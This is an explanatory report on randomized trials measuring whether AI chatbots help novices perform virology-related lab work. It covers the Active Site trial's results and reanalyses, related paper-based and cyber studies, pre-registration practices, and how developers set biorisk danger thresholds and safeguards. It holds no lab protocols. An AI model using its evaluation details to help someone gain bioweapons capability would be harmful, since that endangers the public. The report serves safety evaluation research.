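| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
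| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059, one-sided test for a benefit from AI). People with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people after random assignment,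 and those who left may have differed between the groups.

More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture without AI, which surprised Hong and colleagues. They had expected beginners to struggle, since people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. This result counts against the view that tacit knowledge reliably stops amateurs, at least for basic skills in a stocked laboratory.

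Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks other than pipetting into 22 steps in total and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps, all except the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16.) Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a modest early lead can carry over into later steps. A model that allowed for the order of the steps estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

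### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. The model gives each participant an underlying level of skill and assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are similar to a degree estimated from the data. This pulls an unusual result on one task, such as the AI group's poor performance in cloning, toward the average of the others.

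By the model's estimate, people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind as people without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. For completing the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people completed the sequence with AI than without it.

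The best guess from this trial is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a moderate one. A very large effect is unlikely. The weakest part of the estimate is its extension to a "typical" task, because it generalizes from only five tasks, including pipetting, to tasks nobody tried. If 10% of people complete a task without AI, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 14% complete it with AI.

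### Bad advice and inexperienced hands

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its participants never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

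A later analysis complicates the apparent fit between this result and the skeptics' view that a chatbot can give beginners instructions but they lack the manual skill to carry them out. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the planning stage of molecular cloning, where participants chose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use, a decision that requires no manual skill.

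Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, with the right ones among them. According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the group used a workable plan in their final attempt. Twelve of the 56 completed the task, so the success rate at the bench was closer to 12 in 29 (41%) than 12 in 56 (21%). The original coding of the materials step, one of 22 progress steps, had been too generous to the AI group.

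Why beginners fail matters for predicting how much better models will help them. A more accurate chatbot might help if beginners fail because the chatbot gave them a bad plan, but it will not help much if they fail because they are clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the newer models handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

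SecureBio is on the worried side of this debate, and its prediction resembles the "not yet" reading of earlier null results. But it is better supported, because Rodriguez and colleagues identified specific mistakes and checked whether newer models still make them. The prediction remains in doubt for the lab work, where 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The recoded figures also cover only people with AI, so they don't show how often the internet-only group chose the wrong pieces.

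### How the choice of outcome shapes the conclusion

Around the same time, Zhang and colleagues gave novices many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and found a large uplift. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28% on average, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet. Since the models overlapped, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap between this result and Active Site's. A more likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues scored answers on a computer, while Active Site scored laboratory work.

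Zhang and colleagues describe their overall result as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. This increase is still much larger than any estimate from the Active Site trial.

AI failed to help on only one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology design exercise, where people with AI scored 0.53 on average and people without it scored 0.58. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave every participant the paper the exercise was based on. The result is shaky, since they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it suggests that some of the uplift from AI on written tasks comes from finding the right source. If so, an attacker who already has the source would gain less from AI.

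In the Los Alamos pilot, the apparent benefit of AI depended on which outcome was measured. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without, a ratio of 3. Within two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished, a ratio of 1.33. Tests of the final samples confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without, a ratio of 1.5. Experts also advised people who got stuck, so the later figures partly measure human help. None of these differences is good evidence of uplift. If AI had no effect, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would still fall in the AI group by chance 26% of the time.

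Readers can therefore cite 4.16, the threefold difference or the 21 steps out of 22 as cause for alarm, or 5.2% against 6.6% as reassurance. These numbers are all accurate, but the weight each deserves depends on the attacker one has in mind. Partial progress is worth nothing to an attacker who has eight weeks and no second chance. If the attacker can keep trying for a year, getting further in the first eight weeks may be an early sign of eventual success, which is the argument Hong and colleagues make for their progress measures. That argument is plausible but untested, because the trial stopped on August 22 and nobody knows which participants would have finished with more time.

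Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and conclude that uplift studies should stop testing for significance and focus on describing how AI changes what people do at the bench. Close observation is useful, and it is how they learned about the imaginary red buttons. But replacing a single main outcome with it would make it easier for people to confirm what they already believe, because every reader can find something to agree with in a long description.

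### What the trial left out

Active Site made its trial safe partly by separating the tasks. It gave participants ready-made DNA for the virus task instead of having them use what they had assembled in the cloning task, and it based the RNA task on unrelated material. "Completing the core tasks" therefore means succeeding at three largely separate exercises, and nobody carried one project from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks, especially the cloning.

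The laboratory was fully equipped, so participants did not have to buy equipment or avoid attracting attention while buying it. This probably made the success rates in both arms higher than a real amateur's would be. The effect on uplift is harder to guess, because a chatbot might be very useful for setting up a laboratory, or no use at all when a supplier asks questions.

Other features may have held participants back. They had eight weeks and could work on the tasks only during sessions. The RNA task did not open until session 23, and participants could not start virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. They also chose how to divide their time among the open tasks. These features make the results for single tasks harder to interpret than the primary outcome, because a low success rate may partly reflect how few people attempted the task.

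The trial provides little direct evidence about people who already have training. A graduate student would ask better questions and notice more of a model's errors, so might gain more from AI than a beginner, but might also need it less. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that trials with experts would be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research closer to real weapons requires more oversight.

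### Controls who use AI and models that change

Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was under way, and heard about several problems that apply to it. One is contamination, when people in the control arm use AI anyway. This is far easier than it is for a control arm in a medical trial to get the drug. A related problem is spillover, when people with AI pass on what they learn to people without it.

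The researchers suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate rooms, and an "amnesty" at the end in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Active Site gave participants its own laptops and phones, blocked chatbots and messaging apps, and kept the arms in different spaces. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm said they had sometimes used AI, and removing them did not change any conclusion. But people may underreport cheating, and undetected cheating would make the arms look more alike, biasing the trial toward a reassuring result.

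Stricter rules also create a problem, because fewer and fewer people use an internet without AI. If researchers allow the control arm the AI features now built into ordinary search, measured uplift may shrink while the absolute ability of both groups rises. One interviewee compared this to the frog in slowly heating water. If researchers exclude AI completely, they measure uplift against a baseline that is becoming rare, although this is closer to the comparison in California's law. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state which comparison they have chosen and why it suits the decision at hand.

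The treatment can also change, because a company may update a model or tighten its safeguards without telling anyone. One interviewee had seen what was supposedly the same model begin to refuse more requests. If the change reaches some participants and not others, the comparison is no longer fair. If it reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison is still fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing set of models instead of a single one.

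Active Site gave its AI arm access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore estimates the effect of access to the changing set of models that three companies offered that summer. This is realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but no developer can use the result to measure the effect of one particular product. To study a fixed model, researchers would need companies to guarantee access to an unchanged version for the length of the trial.

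Even a perfectly controlled trial measures only how well today's users perform. Paskov and colleagues report that studies often fail to separate this from how well people will perform after a few years of practice. A four-hour course, like the one Active Site gave, only slightly narrows the gap between the two.

### Cost and delay

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti does not consider the money a serious obstacle, and estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, $2.9 million. Models now beat most benchmarks within months, which shortens the benchmarks' useful life. Righetti says that people who can run such a trial well, particularly its day-to-day operations, are scarcer than money.

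Time is a bigger problem, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, so the trial had tested models that their makers had already replaced.

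### The search for newer trials

As of early December 2026, no completed wet-lab uplift trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The other hands-on studies are older or much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a 2025 wet-lab study by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. A study that small could hardly have been informative, whatever its result.

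The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published more worrying findings in late 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Like Zhang and colleagues' study, this measured performance on paper, and the effect was similar in size. The institute also found that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks. Such a finding needs a control arm, because more than half of the people without AI also succeeded at cell culture in Active Site's study. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including AISI's, as pilot-scale, short, or both.

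AISI also commissioned a randomized trial on AI-assisted cyberattacks, similar in size to Active Site's trial. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports on 157 participants who attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says the company is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. For Beam, it instead ran a small written exercise in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. Every participant had an AI model and nothing else, so the exercise could show which model helped more but not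 how either compared with the internet. The design therefore doesn't support Reflection's reassuring conclusion.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes a test with no human participants. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), an outside firm asked the model to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow that included modifying the DNA of three benign proxy organisms. A simulation is faster than recruiting 153 people and may be a reasonable guide to what AI could do with automated laboratory equipment, but it cannot test tacit knowledge because no one does the work by hand.

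### A regular series of trials

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later, alongside the benchmarks that companies already use for every release. Each trial would test several models together, since adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. The results would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do in a laboratory, which could help companies interpret the scores of models released between trials. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly want one or a few large trials to identify exactly where AI helps, followed by cheap benchmarks built around those points.

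Unlike a single trial, a series would also set a date for checking predictions about whether uplift will appear with the next generation of models. Active Site's control arm already gives later trials a baseline for what beginners can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

The plan works only if companies can reverse their decisions. If a trial finds that a model gives dangerous help, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, and the risk in the months before then may be tolerable. A company that has published the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy, can't take them back. Righetti accepts that the proposal does not cover such releases, or cases where too much harm could occur between trials.

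Even for models that companies can still control, a warning is of little use if the companies take too long to respond. Righetti estimates that recent classifiers that block dangerous requests took teams of engineers months to develop, and argues that companies should build and test such safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

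## Registering hypotheses and analyses in advance

Pre-registration means filing a dated, unalterable record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before anyone sees the data, so that readers can later compare the published paper with the plan. The Active Site trial produced enough results to support many different conclusions, but the team could not choose its main result afterward because it had named its primary outcome in a public registry before participants started. OpenAI's 2024 study had no such record, so nobody could settle the question when Marcus argued that accuracy was obviously the main measure.

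Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, describe two habits that pre-registration should prevent. One is HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), in which researchers notice a pattern and present it as what they had set out to test. The other is p-hacking, in which they make analysis choices, such as whom to exclude, based partly on whether the P value falls below 0.05. People can do both without realizing it. A worried researcher who saw a large effect on cell culture might sincerely remember always thinking that sterile technique was the skill to watch.

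A short registration stops most HARKing because it puts the hypothesis on file. It leaves more room for p-hacking, since a sentence like "we will compare success rates" fits many analyses. Researchers can close that gap with a statistical analysis plan, a longer document that specifies which test they will run, which participants they will include, how they will handle data from people who quit, and which comparisons are exploratory.

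Neither document prevents researchers from leaving a finished study unpublished. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results get published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. A registered report addresses this problem because a journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. The reviewers can also object to the design while there is still time to change it. The main uplift studies have instead come out as institute reports, company posts and preprints, with no such commitment. An ordinary public registration at least shows that a study was planned, which matters in a field where some teams don't expect to publish.

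### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Registration became standard in US heart research around 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later teams had registered with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publishing, and none of the earlier ones had.

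Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their primary outcome afterward, almost half of the registered trials could have reported a success, close to the rate in the earlier period. In that period, 23% of the papers did not specify a primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. They more often measured heart attacks and deaths, which are harder to change than blood pressure or artery width, but this does not explain the fall either. Based on the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that measured illness or death found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. But registration and date coincide completely, so nobody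 can separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Better routine care, for example, may have left new drugs with less to add.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), as described by van den Akker and colleagues, compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap may reflect which studies people submit, since a researcher who expects a null result has more reason to choose a format that guarantees publication.

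Van den Akker and colleagues studied pre-registration without prior journal review by matching 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. They found that the pre-registered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. The pre-registered studies more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed, and they typically had larger samples. Larger samples detect more real effects, which may have hidden some reduction in false positives. Even so, the comparison gives no strong evidence that filing a plan prevents p-hacking.

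Registered reports do not seem to be less novel for being planned in advance. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty.

Parapsychologists, who also work in a field split between believers and skeptics, tried an early version of the registered report. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe how Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, and found circumstantial evidence that it reduced questionable practices. Mainstream psychology took up the problem in earnest much later, after the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that appeared to show that people can see into the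 future. His methods were loose enough to confirm almost anything a researcher believed. *Study preregistration* explains that they resembled the methods of many ordinary studies, which suggested that many ordinary findings might be just as spurious.

A plan is also useless if researchers depart from it without saying so and nobody compares it with the paper. Readers can do much of this comparison for the Active Site trial because the team describes its changes to the plan.

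### The Active Site record

Hong and colleagues report that they filed the first registration on the website AsPredicted before participants began. It named completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome and specified a one-sided test for a benefit from AI. They registered the statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had used AI.

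The analysis plan is the weaker of the two records because someone who writes it after seeing the results can choose a convenient analysis. The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* asks whether researchers have already collected data and warns that answering "yes" is discouraged.

Blinding removes most of this danger. If AI had no effect on anyone, each participant would have had the same result in either arm, and the combined results would have been the same however people were randomly assigned. A team that saw only the combined results would therefore learn nothing about who was in which arm. Whatever rule it picked on that basis, an exact test would still give a false positive at most 5% of the time, unless information about the arms had leaked to the team.

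| Change | When the team made it | What the team could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Easier pipetting standard for moving on to other tasks | Day 2 | Few people were passing |
| Less DNA required in molecular cloning | Before anyone submitted a sample | Nothing about results |
| Fisher's exact test instead of a z-test | In the analysis plan, before unblinding | Total successes, but not by arm |
| Less virus required in virus production | After the trial, before unblinding | Results for everyone, but not by arm |
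| Pooled model of all five tasks | After the main results | Results by arm |

On the second day, so few participants were meeting the pipetting standard that the team let them move on with twice the permitted error. Anyone who still failed could move on after ten days. People with AI typically passed the full standard after about two days and people without it after three, so a strict rule would have delayed the internet-only group more. Relaxing the rule may therefore have slightly reduced AI's advantage on later tasks. The change was reasonable, because about a fifth of participants never met the full standard and might otherwise never have reached the core tasks.

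The cloning change is harmless because the supplied kits could not yield as much DNA as the team originally required, and nobody had yet submitted a sample.

The change to virus production needs more scrutiny because it affects the primary outcome and came after the last session. The team cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original, explaining that participants had received too little DNA to reach the old standard. It set the new standard to match what its own staff could achieve. This is sensible, since a standard that skilled staff cannot meet does not measure beginners' skill. But Hong and colleagues do not report how many participants met the original standard, so readers can't see what difference the change made.

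The amendment may have changed which arm came out ahead, but it cannot have turned a significant result into a null one. A stricter standard could only have reduced the number of people counted as completing the core tasks, which was four with AI and five without. In the most extreme case, all four with AI would still have counted and none of the five without it would have. Fisher's test would then have given P = 0.06, which is not significant.

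The team switched from a z-test to Fisher's exact test because successes were rare. A z-test relies on an approximation that works badly in that case, while Fisher's test calculates the probability directly. Both tests give a clear null result for the primary outcome. For cell culture among all participants, the z-test in its simplest form gives P = 0.04, while Fisher's test gives 0.059, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. But 95 of the 153 participants succeeded at cell culture, so the reason for switching did not apply to that task.

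A reader could therefore object that the original plan would have produced a significant finding on a secondary outcome. This criticism is fair but minor, because a common correction to the z-test also raises the p-value to 0.059, and the team was blinded when it adopted Fisher's test for all the main comparisons. The episode mostly shows that results just above and just below 0.05 can differ very little.

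Hong and colleagues label the pooled model as post-hoc, or devised after the fact, and show what three alternative models would have estimated, so readers can discount it accordingly. The wording is looser elsewhere. Their discussion says that AI "did improve cell culture performance," although the comparison of success rates among all participants was not significant. The claim is based on how quickly people succeeded and how many attempts they needed. Active Site's public summary says that the samples had to meet "pre-specified success criteria" but does not mention that the team had eased some of them.

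### What the fixed primary outcome prevented

Without a registered primary outcome, the team might have emphasized the cell culture result among regular attenders, where the P value was 0.025, over the result among all participants, where it was 0.059. The analysis of regular attenders excluded 13 people with AI, of whom 11 had failed, and 12 without AI, of whom 10 had failed. Although these exclusions were nearly even, they widened the gap in success rates from 14 to 17 percentage points and brought the P value below 0.05.

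There were other significant results. People with AI passed the pipetting exercise sooner and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. A team alarmed about AI could have built its paper around any of these findings and written a plausible introduction arguing that sterile technique is the main barrier for amateurs. A team that wanted to reassure readers could have led with molecular cloning, where people with AI did slightly worse, and argued that assembling DNA is the step that matters.

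Cell culture remained a secondary result. Active Site says it chose completion of all three core tasks as its main measure because a person who fails at any one of them cannot build a virus, a reason that does not depend on which arm did better.

A registered outcome can still prove a poor choice. So few people completed all three tasks that the primary outcome could reveal little. Cell culture had a success rate nearer to half, which made it much better at revealing a difference, but a team must keep to the primary outcome it registered. A later team can do better by registering cell culture as its primary outcome. If it finds the same gap, nobody can say that it chose that outcome after seeing the results.

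Recording predictions in advance also guards against hindsight bias. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. In the post for METR (2026), Righetti calls pre-registered predictions a very useful reference point. Without them, skeptics could have said afterward that everyone expected a null result.

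### Testing in one direction

A two-sided test allows for a difference in either direction. A one-sided test like Active Site's puts the whole 5% allowance for false alarms on one direction, here a benefit from AI, so a given benefit gets roughly half the P value it would get in a two-sided test. For the regular attenders, the cell culture P value of 0.025 would become about 0.05 in a two-sided test, which is the cutoff.

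The one-sided test is a reasonable choice because a developer deciding on safeguards would act much the same whether AI hindered beginners or made no difference to them. It also makes uplift easier to detect, which is sensible if missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Registering the direction in advance is important because a team that waited to see which arm was ahead and then tested in that direction would double its false alarm rate, from 5% to 10%.

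The drawback is that Active Site's main test cannot show that AI made people perform worse, so it could not have confirmed a skeptic's prediction that chatbots would mislead novices. Such harm is a realistic possibility, since Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task.

A one-sided test can miss an effect in the direction researchers did not expect. Two of the medical trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed found that the treatment significantly harmed patients. With a one-sided test for benefit, those trials would have looked like ordinary null results. Hong and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also reporting two-sided confidence intervals.

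### Registering a biased scenario

Pre-registration can also make a self-confirming study look more respectable. A team could register a scenario with a determined attacker, a stocked laboratory and a task that suits AI, follow its plan, and present the result as rigorous. Registering RAND's scenarios would not have helped the team that spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues more broadly that reforms such as pre-registration are necessary but leave researchers chasing publishable results instead of solving problems.

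The objection is correct that registration cannot make a scenario realistic. But registration puts the assumptions in writing before anyone knows the result. If critics object at that point, no one can accuse them of reacting to an unwelcome finding, and researchers who get a null result cannot claim that they had meant to test a different scenario.

These benefits depend on critics reading the plan early enough. A plan in a registry may go unread, whereas a journal has to find reviewers for a registered report. Active Site used a less formal substitute, consulting an advisory board on the design. Its members included Vogel, a longtime critic of how experts assess bioweapons threats, and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial. When a scenario is too hazardous to publish, outside critics cannot examine it in this way, and a team may have to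 register it under seal.

### Guidelines for AI trials

Until recently, researchers running uplift trials had to borrow their standards from medicine or psychology. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, adapts these standards into 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. Under the guidelines, researchers should register the protocol before the study and publish the analysis plan with its version history. They should name one primary outcome, or a composite with justified weights, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. They should also list in advance the ways the study could fail, such as participants ignoring the AI, and say how they would detect each one.

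Under the guidelines, researchers should not change a measure during a study. If they must, they should report the results under both the old and the new version. Active Site followed much of the guidelines, but when it changed its measure of virus production, it did not report how many people met the original standard.

The paper also ranks studies by how far outsiders can check them. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share the materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the code runs and that the registration was complete before data collection. The highest level requires others to repeat the analysis or the study. Active Site has made its plans and analysis code public, but the account of its amendments comes from the team itself.

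The most demanding guideline replaces the usual significance cutoff of 0.05 with 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early false positives could set bad precedents. None of Active Site's comparisons of success rates would come close to meeting the stricter cutoff. The team would have needed 1.7 to 2 times as many participants, depending on whether the test was one-sided, to keep the same chance of detecting the effect it had planned for.

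A strict cutoff makes sense for a company that wants to advertise that its product boosts productivity, but it suits biorisk less well, because missing a real effect there may be the worse mistake. A developer that followed the 0.005 rule and treated any higher p-value as reassuring would be using a standard that looks rigorous but favors the answer the developer wants. The guidelines reduce this problem by calling for effect sizes and confidence intervals, and by suggesting equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect larger than a stated size. They also recommend describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

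The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Many of the individual rules have long track records in other fields, but their combination and the adaptations to AI do not.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also state beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice. Hong and colleagues set a cutoff for statistical significance, but they do not say in their paper how much uplift would have counted as dangerous. They note that the field has no consensus on this.

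## Fixing the danger threshold before the result

Pre-registration settles what researchers will measure and how they will analyze it, but people can still disagree about what the result means. Active Site registered its primary outcome, and the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes a doubling of beginners' success rate but excludes a tenfold increase. Because nobody had said beforehand how much uplift would be too much, whether the trial is reassuring depends on which increase the reader considers dangerous.

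Statistical significance doesn't settle that question, since it concerns only whether the data are compatible with no effect. Suppose 1,000 beginners attempt a laboratory task with AI and 1,000 without, and 300 succeed with AI compared with 200 without it. The risk ratio is 1.5, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.75, which is highly significant. But if danger starts at a doubling, the result is reassuring, because the whole interval lies below 2. A null result from a small trial, by contrast, may still be compatible with a doubling or more.

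### The parts of a threshold

A threshold is the result that a developer or regulator has said would count as dangerous or trigger safeguards. To leave little room for argument later, it has to specify seven things.

| Part | Question it answers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who is using the AI? | Adults with one college biology course and no laboratory experience |
| Task | What do they have to do? | Three named laboratory exercises with harmless organisms, within eight weeks |
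| Model | Which version, with which safeguards? | The version due for release, with its safety classifiers off |
| Comparison | What does the control arm use? | Internet search without AI |
| Effect size | How much uplift is too much? | Twice the success rate, and at least 5 percentage points more |
| Certainty | How sure must anyone be, and of what? | 95% confidence that uplift is below that size |
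| Action | What happens otherwise? | The company adds named safeguards before release |

If any part of the threshold is missing, people can reinterpret the result. A threshold that gives only a ratio would count two successes in 100, compared with one in 100, as a doubling. If the threshold doesn't specify the version of the model, a developer can test a product that refuses most questions and compare its score with a limit meant for the model without safeguards. If it doesn't specify an action, crossing it changes only how people describe the model.

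### One result, two decisions

The level of certainty a company requires can by itself determine whether a result counts as dangerous. Suppose a company has said that a doubling of the success rate is dangerous, and its trial has 100 people in each arm. Thirty succeed with AI and 20 without it, so the risk ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 2.46. The model passes if only the estimate has to be below 2, but fails if the whole interval does.

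The interval extends above 2 and far below it, so the result neither rules out danger nor shows it. The company therefore adds safeguards under the rule "act unless danger is ruled out" but does nothing under the rule "act only if danger is shown." The two rules agree only when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

| Successes with AI and without | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Act unless danger is ruled out | Act only if danger is shown |
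|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 20 of 100 | 1.5 (0.92 to 2.46) | Act | Do not act |
| 300 and 200 of 1,000 | 1.5 (1.28 to 1.75) | Do not act | Do not act |
| 600 and 200 of 1,000 | 3.0 (2.62 to 3.43) | Act | Act |

The first rule also gives companies more reason to do good research, because a company that runs a small, inconclusive trial has to pay for safeguards and may prefer to pay for a better trial. Under the second rule, running a small trial is the cheapest way to avoid acting.

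Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards, adding safeguards minimizes expected harm whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the cutoff would be 50%.

Unnecessary safeguards block legitimate biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A precautionary rule must also specify what result would count as ruling out danger. Otherwise, its supporters can treat every study as confirming their alarm and justifying more safeguards.

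### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it had not ruled out danger. In one of Anthropic's tests, participants wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without AI. According to Ho and Berg, the company's threshold for "significant additional risk" was a fivefold uplift over an internet-only baseline score of 25%.

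*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares past studies and gives the result as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each condition. Opus 4 therefore reached about half the stated danger level. Anthropic activated the protections anyway, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action."

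That choice was defensible because a ratio from so few people is very uncertain and written plans leave out the laboratory work. A company that acted only on demonstrated danger could have used the same ratio to justify doing nothing.

The threshold itself is harder to defend. Ho and Berg point out that a fivefold uplift from 25% would require a score of 125%, and that Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, so no model could have crossed the threshold and a company could always report that its models were below it. They also found no published scoring rubric and no explanation of how the threshold was chosen. They accept that publishing a rubric might help an attacker, but publishing the maximum score would not. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its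 best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

### What developers use now

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. They describe both thresholds in words, without saying how much uplift would meet them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty."

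Anthropic released the next version, 5.2, on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic again judged the model to be below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply for access to Mythos.

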